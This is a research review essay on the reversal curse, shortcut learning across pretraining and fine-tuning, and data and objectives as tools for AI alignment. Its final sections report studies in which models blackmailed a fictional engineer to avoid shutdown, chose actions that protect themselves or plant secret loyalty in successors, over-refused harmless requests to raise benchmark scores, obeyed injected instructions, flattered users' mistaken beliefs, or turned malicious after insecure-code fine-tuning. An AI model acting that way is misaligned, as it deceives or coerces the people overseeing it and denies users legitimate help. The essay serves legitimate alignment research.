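### Two entries for one fact

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that when masking repairs the reversal curse, the model stores a single fact that it can retrieve in either direction. They used four benchmarks: artificial symbols, comparisons between made-up creatures, the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues, and a hierarchy of made-up categories. The training data generally included other facts in both directions, so the models could learn that the relations were reversible, but it included each test fact in only one direction.

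The researchers compared next-token prediction with two masked methods. One was BERT's ordinary masked objective. The other kept next-token prediction but put a partly masked copy of each sentence in front of the complete one, so that the model had to fill the gaps as it wrote the sentence out. Next-token prediction alone scored near zero on all four benchmarks. The BERT-style models scored 100% on the symbols, 60.2% on the creatures and 86.4% on the celebrities, and the masked-copy models 99.5%, 16.7% and 45.0%. (On the creatures and celebrities this compares BERT-Large with the much larger Gemma 3, so it says little about which masked method is better.)

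They then repeated the training without ever masking the source, the entity that a reversed question asks for. The models still saw it beside the target in every sentence and practised predicting the other words. Reversal accuracy fell to 0% with both methods on all three benchmarks where this change was possible. The models therefore needed practice predicting the source from the target, not just context from both sides. For the BERT-style model on the symbols, even this practice worked reliably only when training sometimes masked the target as well.

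Another test involved no reversal. The researchers trained a BERT-style model on "$A>B$" without ever masking $B$, then asked it to complete "$A>$", as in the training text. $B$ had been visible at every training step, but the model had only used it as a clue and had not learned to produce it as an answer, so it scored 0%.

The successful models had learned more than an association between $A$ and $B$. On the symbols and the creatures, they never answered $A$ when the researchers put $B$ in the wrong role. For example, after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than [blank]" with "femp".

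To see how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the models' internal states just before each answer. The states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. With the masked-copy method, a linear classifier could not tell whether a change in state led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. With the BERT-style method, the classifier mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that the models probably store two entries, one for each direction.

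The internal comparisons are weaker evidence for this than the masking experiments. The answer to one question is $B$ and the answer to the other is $A$, so the states just before answering should differ even if both draw on a single stored fact. A linear classifier would also miss a nonlinear link, as the researchers acknowledge. Their two measures give conflicting results about which method groups facts more strongly by source.

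Separate entries for the two directions of a fact fit the theory of masked diffusion models, although storage in that theory is shared. The two word orders "[blank] is $B$" and "$B$ is [blank]" share $Y_{A,B}$, the association from $B$ to $A$. The association from $A$ to $B$ is a different number, $Y_{B,A}$, which masked training has to learn separately.

A more direct test would be to teach a repaired model a fact in both directions, then retrain it on a new answer in only one. If the model still gave the old answer in the other direction, it would have two entries for the fact in the sense that matters to users, because correcting one would leave the other unchanged. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which editing a next-token model's facts in one direction didn't change them in the reverse direction.

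### A gap in training or a shortcut

Failing to reverse a single fact is not a shortcut, because the model isn't relying on a spurious feature. When the model is given Daphne Barrington's name and identifies her film, it is using the fact correctly, and it can do this for newly worded questions. A network that relies on texture gives a particular wrong answer when shape and texture conflict. GPT-3 instead favored none of the names, as one would expect if it had never learned the answer.

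To teach a model the reverse of a fact, the training has to include the missing prediction, through random masking or through text that states the fact the other way round. When Zhu and colleagues stated people's jobs in both orders, the gap between forward and backward questions almost disappeared. More text in the same order adds nothing. Counterexamples and harder negatives can weaken other shortcuts by making their cues unreliable, but here there is no misleading cue to remove.

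But failing to learn the general rule for reversing facts is arguably a shortcut. Ordinary text states many facts in both orders, so a model that could reverse facts could predict the second statement from the first and lower its loss. Memorizing each direction separately also lowers the loss, but it fails when one direction is missing from the text.

Networks can learn to reverse facts under some conditions. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary transformers on facts in which a single learned vector stood for each person. The models saw both directions for 50,000 people and one direction for 30,000 others. On the untrained directions, their mean reciprocal rank was about 0.95, where 1 means that the right answer always came first. When the researchers replaced each vector with a two-token name, accuracy was 0.0%. A missing prediction target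 therefore does not by itself prevent a model from learning the reverse direction. Wang and Sun suggest that a transformer fails to connect a name it reads with the same name as an output. A contrastive loss that predicted vectors for whole names restored much of the ability, but it did worse in deeper networks and when many people shared a first or last name. The researchers also had to tell the network where each name ended.

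Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept next-token prediction and changed the data. The original data stated that Alice's husband is Bob, and they added that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. No training question mentioned Bob and had the answer Alice. A model with a billion parameters still correctly answered about half of the questions like "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none after training on the original facts alone. It got nearly all of them right when the names were single tokens, but only 10% when they were three tokens long.

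The added sentences also created a shortcut. In "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice", the model can get the answer by copying the name after "wife of". On the test question about Bob's wife, the same rule gives the wrong answer, "Bob". The model gave that answer almost every time after a few training steps, then mostly stopped, and later began to drift back toward it.

Masking is the more dependable remedy if developers only need answers in both directions, because they can see which predictions the training covers. To find out whether a model has learned that facts are reversible, they need to test it on facts where no training example, masked or not, required it to predict the answer from the question. Coda-Forno and colleagues' masked models scored zero on that test.

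## What survives fine-tuning

Masked training can teach a model to recall facts in both directions, but developers usually fine-tune a model before anyone uses it, and the fine-tuning data may contain another shortcut. A difference between pretraining objectives matters in practice only if it still affects the model's answers after fine-tuning. The difference seems to fade quickly when a shortcut almost always works in the fine-tuning data, and to last much longer when those data don't train the model to behave differently.

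### When a shortcut overwrites earlier training

*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* has the clearest example of fading. The researchers blended one of ten textures, one per class, into each CIFAR-10 photograph and trained two convolutional networks in two stages. In the first stage, the texture matched the object's class only 10% of the time, which is chance. After that stage, when the object and texture indicated different classes, the networks chose the texture's class 6.8% of the time. In the second stage, the texture was a highly reliable guide to the class. The networks chose the texture's class 82.7% of the time after one epoch of this stage, and always did after 48.

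The first stage still made some difference early on. Networks first trained on textures that matched 75% of the time chose the texture in 99.4% of cases after the same single epoch. But this was a harsh test, because the networks recognized only 30.5% of the objects in conflict images before the second stage and so had little object recognition to lose. The study also varied the data in the first stage, not the objective, so it shows how fast new data can overwrite earlier training but not how long the effect of an objective lasts.

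A strong pretrained encoder doesn't prevent a classifier from relying on texture. The same researchers froze seven kinds of image features, from raw pixels to DINOv2 and a CLIP model, and trained only a linear classifier on each. When texture matched the class in 75% of the training images, the classifiers classified 29.3% of conflict images by texture. When texture always matched the class, that figure rose to 85.5%.

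They also tested the classifiers with the texture removed. Accuracy was 62.7% after training with 75% matches, but 35.6% after training with perfect matches. Both sets of classifiers used the same frozen features, so the second set had access to the information about the object but hadn't learned to use it. This fits the theory of gradient starvation, as well as Tu and colleagues' finding that pretraining helped BERT only when the training data contained counterexamples.

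### Biases that the new data leave alone

A model can keep its old response to a cue that never appears in the fine-tuning data. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and pretrained a network on the modified dataset. They then adapted the network to other tasks whose training images had no yellow squares. Adding the square to test images still caused extra mistakes. The effect was stronger when they froze the encoder and trained only a new last layer than when they fine-tuned every layer.

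They explain this with a linear classifier. For weights $w$ and a training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the gradient of the logistic loss is

$$(\sigma(w\cdot x_i)-y_i)\,x_i.$$

In a linear model with weights $w$, every fine-tuning update is a multiple of some training example $x_i$. If the cue lies in a direction $v$ that no example contains, then $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every example, and fine-tuning never changes $v\cdot w$, the model's response to the cue. *LEVI* (2024) considers fine-tuning data that have a spurious feature of their own. The fine-tuned model can then rely on both this feature and the one from pretraining, and generalize worse than either the pretrained model or one trained from scratch.

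Ordinary features persist in the same way. Salman and colleagues pretrained a model to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared with every dog and no cat. They then fine-tuned it on photographs without people, but the presence of a person still affected its answers, whether or not they froze the encoder during fine-tuning. Standard ImageNet models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were also still sensitive to round yellow shapes, which are associated with tennis balls in ImageNet. Models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch didn't have this sensitivity.

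Fine-tuning on data where the cue doesn't predict the class can remove the bias. When the yellow square appeared equally often in every class, fine-tuning all the layers corrected the model, but retraining only the last layer did not fully correct it.

Fine-tuning on more data can also remove bias learned in pretraining. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pretrained one network to recognize gender and others to recognize less gendered attributes such as hats. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network to detect 11 other facial attributes, and measured bias as the difference between women and men in the rate of false detections. With 1,024 fine-tuning images, the gender network was more biased than the others on only four attributes. Its extra bias disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes. The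 inherited bias was larger when the attribute was harder to see than gender or more strongly correlated with it in the fine-tuning data.

Small changes to the fine-tuning data had a large effect on bias when Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned models from five starting points, including networks pretrained with SimCLR and MoCo. At detecting bags under the eyes, the MoCo model was the most accurate and also the most biased. When women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the fine-tuning images, its false detection rates for women and men differed by 46 percentage points. The difference fell to 27 points with 30% women, with no loss of accuracy, and to 5 points with 40% women, with a small loss. So a developer who knows about a bias can often correct it without choosing a different pretraining method.

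### How pretraining changes which feature is easiest

These results suggest that pretraining determines which features a network can use with little further change, and that fine-tuning mostly selects the most available feature that fits the labels. A feature's availability is how little the network must change to use it, and its predictability is how well it matches the right answers. Both terms come from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023).

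*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when several features predict the label, a network may mainly strengthen the one that was easiest to decode before training, sometimes even if another predicts the label better. The other features often remain partly decodable. For language models, Lovering and others found in 2021 that they could predict a feature's influence from how easily it could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data gave for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) also reports a preference for easily extracted features in models fine-tuned with rewards instead of labelled examples.

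*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* gives availability a formula:

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^\top K g}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}.$$

Here $g$ lists the label, $+1$ or $-1$, that a feature would give each training example, and $K_{ij}$ measures how much a training step on example $j$ changes the network's output on example $i$. Availability is high when learning from one example also helps with the others that share its label.

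In the experiment on dogs, cats and colour, this measure favoured the true label throughout training when the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. Without pretraining, it favoured the shortcut early and late in training. But the pretrained network still relied on shortcuts in two other datasets. It recognized 92.7% of water birds over water but 47.2% over land, and 82.7% of blond women but 40.4% of blond men. ImageNet's labels include many kinds of bird, so having learned related categories isn't always enough to prevent shortcuts.

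The measure describes shortcut learning better than it predicts it. The researchers defined the shortcut label from the groups that the trained network misclassified. On the bird photographs, with the usual cross-entropy loss, the shortcut led in availability by 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 across five runs.

Pretraining can also make a new shortcut available while weakening an old one. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park et al., 2022) compared networks trained from scratch on Waterbirds with networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Adding a yellow patch to a picture raised the from-scratch networks' confidence in "land bird" by 12 points but lowered the pretrained networks' confidence by 4. Adding a human face to the background raised the pretrained networks' confidence by 4 points and lowered the from-scratch networks' confidence by 1. Pretraining on ImageNet had probably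 made faces easier to detect, and faces helped predict the labels in the fine-tuning data.

### Frozen encoders, new last layers and full fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model may use a shortcut because its encoder doesn't represent the core feature, or because its last layer gives that feature too little weight. Retraining the last layer, as in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), can distinguish these causes. This method keeps the encoder fixed and trains a new linear classifier on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group, so the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

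*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to encoders before and after fine-tuning. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. On MNLI, the spurious feature was a negation word in the second sentence. Such words often appear in examples labeled "contradiction".

| Encoder and task | Pretrained encoder, new last layer | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, then new last layer |
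|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 88.2 | 68.9 | 91.1 |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 37.4 | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| BERT-Large, MNLI | 34.4 | 70.6 | 76.6 |
| DeBERTa-Base, MNLI | 58.5 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| DeBERTa-Large, MNLI | 61.8 | 81.2 | 84.8 |

(Another set of runs gave 92.9 instead of 91.1 for ResNet-50.)

On Waterbirds, the fine-tuned model often relied on the background, but its encoder still represented the birds well. Most of that ability came from pretraining, since the encoder reached 88.2% without training on Waterbirds. The results for CelebA were similar. Giving the fine-tuned model a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 44.0% to 89.4%.

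On MNLI, by contrast, the pretrained BERT encoders scored barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Any information they held about how two sentences relate was not in a form that a linear classifier could use, so fine-tuning had to make it usable. Freezing the encoder to protect it from the shortcut would have made the model nearly useless for this task.

The choice between freezing and full fine-tuning therefore depends on what the encoder already represents and on the new data. Freezing preserves both core features and inherited biases, such as the response to the yellow square, and the new last layer can still learn a shortcut if its training data are skewed. Full fine-tuning can remove inherited biases and learn missing features, but it can also add a shortcut. Retraining the last layer afterwards did best in every row of the table, but someone must know the spurious feature and label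 examples for it.

In another comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, whether a network was pretrained mattered more than which of four objectives it was pretrained with. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks that started from random weights or had been pretrained on ImageNet, either with its labels or with DINO, SimCLR or Barlow Twins, three label-free methods that match altered copies of a picture. After they retrained the last layer, the network pretrained with labels had the highest worst-group accuracy, and the label-free methods were close behind. The network that started from random weights did much worse on Waterbirds and on satellite images, but came closer on CelebA.

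This comparison is narrow, because the three label-free objectives are similar and none is masked or generative. Retraining the last layer also hides differences in how much each fine-tuned model had relied on the shortcut. Park and colleagues compared shape bias and found that a gap between their contrastive and masked models remained after fine-tuning. Their comparison is not fully controlled, but it is more direct evidence that some effect of the objective can last.

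### A lasting trace of next-token training

Experiments on text encoders provide better controlled evidence that an objective can leave a lasting difference. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) continued training encoders on medical text after they had been pretrained with masking. They switched some encoders to next-token prediction for most of this training and then returned them to masking. They trained others with masking throughout, using the same data and compute.

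To compare two encoders, they gave both the same texts and calculated, for each encoder, how similar its internal vectors were for every pair of texts. This produces two tables of similarities, $K$ and $L$. After centring them, the measure, called centred kernel alignment, is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert}.$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) equals 1 if two encoders arrange the texts in the same way, and the divergence is $1-\text{CKA}$. The divergence between the encoders trained with and without the next-token phase was 56.5% for the Base model (150 million parameters) and 67.2% for the Large model (350 million). Another eight billion tokens of masked training changed the Base figure by only 0.6 points.

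These figures are less striking than they sound, because two Base encoders that both used masking throughout and differed only in their random seeds still diverged by 49.7%. The effect of the next-token phase is much clearer in the first eight layers, where it changed the Base encoder 5 to 44 times as much as a new seed did.

The change also affected performance after fine-tuning. On eight French medical tasks, the Base encoder averaged 61.6% with the next-token phase and 58.9% with masking alone. Most of the benefit disappeared when Touchent and de la Clergerie froze the first eight layers during the next-token phase (59.3%), but not when they froze the middle layers instead (61.2%). The next-token phase therefore improved the encoder in a way that lasted through both further masked training and fine-tuning.

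The effect may be weaker in the other direction. A next-token model that went through a masked phase and then returned to next-token prediction kept a divergence of only 26.3%. Touchent and de la Clergerie suggest that next-token prediction erases more because it trains on every token, while their final masked phase trained on 15% of them. The models came from different families and worked in different languages, so the comparison is only suggestive.

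None of these tests measures shortcut use. Two encoders can keep different internal arrangements and still follow the same shortcut, or the difference might change which shortcut is easiest to learn. Fine-tuning both kinds of encoder on data with a known shortcut would help settle this.

### Removing part of the fine-tuning update

If a model learns to rely on a shortcut during fine-tuning, removing part of what fine-tuning changed might reduce that reliance. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, tried this on three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into components ordered by size, a singular value decomposition:

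$$\Delta W=W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{original}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

They kept the largest components, discarded the rest and added the result back to the original weights, without any retraining.

They tested the models on toxic comments, inference, duplicate questions and fact checking, and measured the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails. In all 12 combinations of model and task, truncation narrowed this gap while costing less than two points of accuracy. The reductions ranged from 23% to 68%, and the best results came from keeping only 5% to 20% of the components. (The abstract mentions a fivefold reduction, but 68% is about threefold.)

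The choice of which components to keep matters. On toxic comments, keeping the smallest components hurt accuracy faster than it narrowed the gap, and keeping a random selection gave results in between. LoRA, a common method that restricts the update to a few components from the start of fine-tuning, didn't narrow the gap in the same way. Sun and Troitskii suggest that ordinary fine-tuning puts the task's broad patterns into the large components and weaker, less consistent regularities, including shortcuts, into the small ones.

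Another explanation is that truncation moves the model partway back to its original weights, which may not have had the gap. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The method needs no group labels, but they chose how many components to keep by looking at the gap, and measuring the gap requires those labels.

They also tested a case where truncation shouldn't be selective. They added a marker to every negative film review and to no positive ones, so the marker alone was enough to classify every review during fine-tuning. The smallest model's accuracy on balanced test data fell to about 51%, from about 87% before fine-tuning. As they removed more of the update, accuracy rose and the gap shrank because the model was reverting to its original state. As in the CIFAR-10 experiment, a perfectly reliable shortcut had overwritten good behaviour.

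Together with the results from retrained last layers, this suggests that much of a model's reliance on a shortcut enters during fine-tuning, as a change in how the model uses features it already has. Pretraining can still influence how large that change is. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues this for cases where the spurious feature $S$ is part of what a language model writes, such as a harmful persona that accompanies a coding task $T$. The loss then splits roughly into

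$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(T)]+\mathbb{E}[-\log p(S\mid T)],$$

and the less the pretrained model expects $S$ to accompany $T$, the larger the gradient from the second term. If the same holds for classification, an arbitrary marker should produce large changes to the weights, while a link the model already half expects, such as overlapping words and agreement, should produce small ones. Truncation would then work best on shortcuts that pretraining had already made familiar. Sun and Troitskii's results are compatible with this, but they didn't test it.

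## Objectives and data as means of alignment

A shortcut can make a bird classifier less accurate. In a chat model that acts on someone's behalf, it can also affect whether the model behaves as its developers intend, which is the concern of AI alignment. Developers train such a model on examples of good behaviour, then test it on similar examples. The model may pass because it learned the intended principle, such as not stating what it believes to be false, or because it learned a cue that coincided with good behaviour in training. If it learned the cue, it will fail wherever the cue is missing.

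Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) encountered this problem repeatedly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had teams of AI agents search for ways to fine-tune small open models against ten alignment failures, and scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score it closed. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to process, and could see its score on just one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third.

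A model can also pass a narrow test by learning to refuse more often. On one benchmark of harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that didn't.

One of the agents' methods against deception trained the model on pairs of examples that were identical except that a planted statement was true in one ("the capital of Australia is Canberra") and false in the other. The model had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed by reacting to the presence of a planted statement. Contrastive training applies the same idea when it uses negatives that share the shortcut feature.

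### Human feedback during pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether a different pretraining objective helps with alignment. It compared ordinary next-token prediction with five objectives that also use a score for how acceptable each piece of text is. Every model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. Automatic tools scored each sentence of ordinary text and each line of code.

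| Objective | How it uses the scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops low-scoring documents and repeats the rest | Strong improvement, but the largest loss of general ability on two tasks |
| Conditional training | Puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line | Among the best trade-offs on all three tasks |
| Unlikelihood | Pushes down the probability of each token in low-scoring text | Large improvement on toxicity, small on the other two |
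| Reward-weighted regression | Gives high-scoring text more weight in the loss | Slight improvement, clear loss of general ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same, relative to the score the model expected | Slight improvement, clear loss of general ability |

With conditional training, users put the "good" marker at the start of the text they want the model to write. On the toxicity task, this method cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. On ordinary text, the model was slightly better than the standard one at predicting the last word of a passage, and about as good after fine-tuning on a set of language tasks. For code, the model solved fewer programming problems than the standard one. On the more lenient of two measures, only filtering closed that gap.

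Korbak and colleagues also tested whether feedback has to start early. They took standard models that had completed half or 90% of their training and used feedback only for the rest. On personal information, the average score, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. The early start mattered more under attack. After ten rounds of increasingly effective adversarial prompts, the model trained with feedback throughout scored as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one round. But no objective made a model safe, since scores were still getting worse after the tenth round.

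These results look like a victory for changing the objective, but the loss for conditional training is

$$-\sum_i\big[\log p(c^i\mid \text{earlier text})+\log p(x^i\mid c^i,\text{earlier text})\big],$$

where $c^i$ is the marker and $x^i$ the sentence that follows it. This is ordinary next-token prediction on text with extra tokens. Filtering also keeps the ordinary loss and changes only the text. The three objectives that really changed the loss did worse overall, apart from unlikelihood on toxicity. The marker's position may be part of the reason for conditional training's success. Like the label at the start of a comment in Li and colleagues' generative classifier, it lets every later word teach the model how good and bad text differ.

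The experiment also can't show that the models learned the intended principle, because the same tools scored the training text and the finished models. If a toxicity classifier rates text as more toxic when it mentions a minority group, a model can get a better score by not mentioning the group.

Later work mostly developed the data side of the idea. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2, also from 2023, got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of its pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maini and others again built human preferences into pretraining in 2025. It also cites that work as evidence that models can end up safer when their pretraining data include some toxic text, because they learn to represent what they should avoid.

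### The same objective with different documents

Tice and colleagues kept next-token prediction as the objective and varied the training text about AI. They hypothesized that a model trained on many stories about scheming AIs will predict that an AI assistant schemes, and so will scheme when it plays that role. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One used ordinary web text, and one used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

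The researchers tested the models with 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer an AI two actions, one of them misaligned. In one example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. They had generated thousands of synthetic documents for each of 2,671 questions and none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

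| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% is the most informative result because it occurred on questions with no matching documents. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference, and the documents about misaligned AIs moved it to about chance. They made no difference on the questions without matching documents. Removing the discussion of AI lowered misalignment on both sets of questions, which is better evidence that ordinary web text has some harmful influence.

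It is less clear what the model trained on good examples learned. The same chat model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and the misaligned action usually gives the AI more power or protects it from shutdown. A model could answer nearly all the questions by predicting that the AI in the story takes the more self-denying option. That might be a good rule for an AI to follow, but a choice between two written options doesn't show whether the model would follow it during a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are too weak for such tests.

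The difference remained after identical post-training on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference comparisons. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But not all the effects of pretraining persisted, since the model trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove a bad behaviour more easily when the model has learned more about it.

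The documents don't have to be present from the start of pretraining. In a comparison of post-trained models, misalignment was 13.2% when documents with good examples were included throughout pretraining and 15.2% when the researchers added them only in a final billion tokens, with a tenth as much synthetic text. Average accuracy across seven ability tests fell by two to four points. The researchers were able to do only one run of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

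The effects of training on a much smaller amount of data may not last. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associate helpful AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The comparison favoured the documents, which supplied 5.12 million tokens to learn from, while the answers supplied 0.19 million. The first model's advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

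### Demonstrations with and without reasons

The clearest evidence about cues and principles comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In an earlier test, Claude and other models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time across three kinds of test scenario.

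Fine-tuning on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always resisted temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant still resisted every time but more often explained why. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

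A dataset quite unlike the test worked just as well. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the AI itself is never tempted. Three million tokens of this advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of temptation scenarios, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on temptation scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on temptation scenarios. This would be expected if Sonnet 4.5 had partly learned to recognize the kind of scene.

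A possible explanation is that a simple rule, such as "decline in scenes like this one", can predict most of a short refusal, so a model that has learned the rule already has low loss on it. A reply that weighs the interests of the people involved contains many words that the rule doesn't predict, and they keep supplying gradient. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this, and their experiments don't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of reply quality. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%, but that step could have improved the replies in many ways.

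Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model had absorbed in pretraining. They suspected that Claude behaved like fictional AIs in situations its safety training didn't cover. In support of this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the name was partly a cue for good behaviour. They continued next-token training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

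### The objective against the data in fine-tuning

Results from Anthropic and from Tice and colleagues show that data can do much to align a model even when the objective stays the same. The best counterevidence comes from an experiment by Chen and colleagues on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They repeated their agents' search on a two-billion-parameter model and restricted what the agents could change.

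| What the agents could change | Share of the safety gap closed |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with plain fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any data, with plain fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any data, with a self-distillation loss added | 18.7% |
| Anything, including the model's internal states | 26.4% |

("Any data" excluded benchmark questions and text from stronger models.)

Self-distillation trains a model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. One way to use it against sycophancy is to add the term

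$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big),$$

where $x$ is a question, $x'$ is the same question with the user's opinion attached, $p_0$ is the frozen copy and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The term is zero when the opinion makes no difference to the answer. It penalizes the use of one particular cue directly, and for every possible next token, whereas plain fine-tuning supplies a single correct token at a time.

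The size of the gain depends partly on the scoring. The score is a geometric mean over several benchmarks, so one bad result lowers it more than it would lower a simple average. Plain fine-tuning with any data closed 37.0% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.1% on another, while adding self-distillation closed 61.9% and 12.9%. The simple average of those two results roughly doubled, from about 19% to 37%, while the reported score quadrupled. Each row of the table also comes from a single search. In other experiments on the same model and failure, repeated searches differed by more than the six-to-nine-point gaps Chen and colleagues were trying to measure. Self-distillation's advantage over plain fine-tuning is larger than this variation, but the difference between 18.7% and 26.4% is not. The researchers didn't run these methods on their held-out benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show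 that the better objective taught the principle.

There are reasons not to apply this result to pretraining. Self-distillation needs a frozen model that already answers well when nobody pressures it, and no such model exists at the start of pretraining. The agents also had little data, since each method trained for about 30 minutes and could use only public text, templates and what a small model could write itself. Pretraining data are much larger and more varied.

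Even in fine-tuning, data alone can achieve much more with a stronger model. In the same paper, an AI agent that could only write training data used about 2,400 examples to raise an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent had optimized the audit score directly, so the two models may differ more on other measures.

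### Harmful personas as spurious correlations

Fine-tuning can also make a well-behaved model worse. In 2025, Betley and others found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* treats this as shortcut learning. The insecure code came from a model instructed to hide its flaws as a malicious programmer would, so every example combined a task with a persona. If a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on which persona $r$ it adopts, then

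$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_r p(y\mid x,r)\,p(r\mid x).$$

Fine-tuning on insecure code can lower the loss by making a malicious persona more likely for every prompt, even those unrelated to code. When Betley and others presented the same code as teaching material, the broader misalignment didn't appear.

The proposed way to recognize such a persona is that it surprises the pretrained model, so its gradient is large and points in nearly the same direction for every example. The varied details of the task pull in many directions. Under these assumptions, the largest component of the weight change, $u_1v_1^\top$, approximates the persona's direction, $u_Sv_S^\top$:

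$$1-|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S|\;\le\;\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{2m}{\sqrt d}+\frac{C\tau}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

The left side is zero for a perfect match. On the right, $s$ is the strength of the persona's gradient, $m$ is the size of the task's average gradient, $d$ is roughly the number of distinct directions in it, $\tau$ bounds the variation between examples, $N$ is the number of examples and $C$ is a constant. More data shrinks only the last term. The estimate is good when the persona is surprising and the task is varied.

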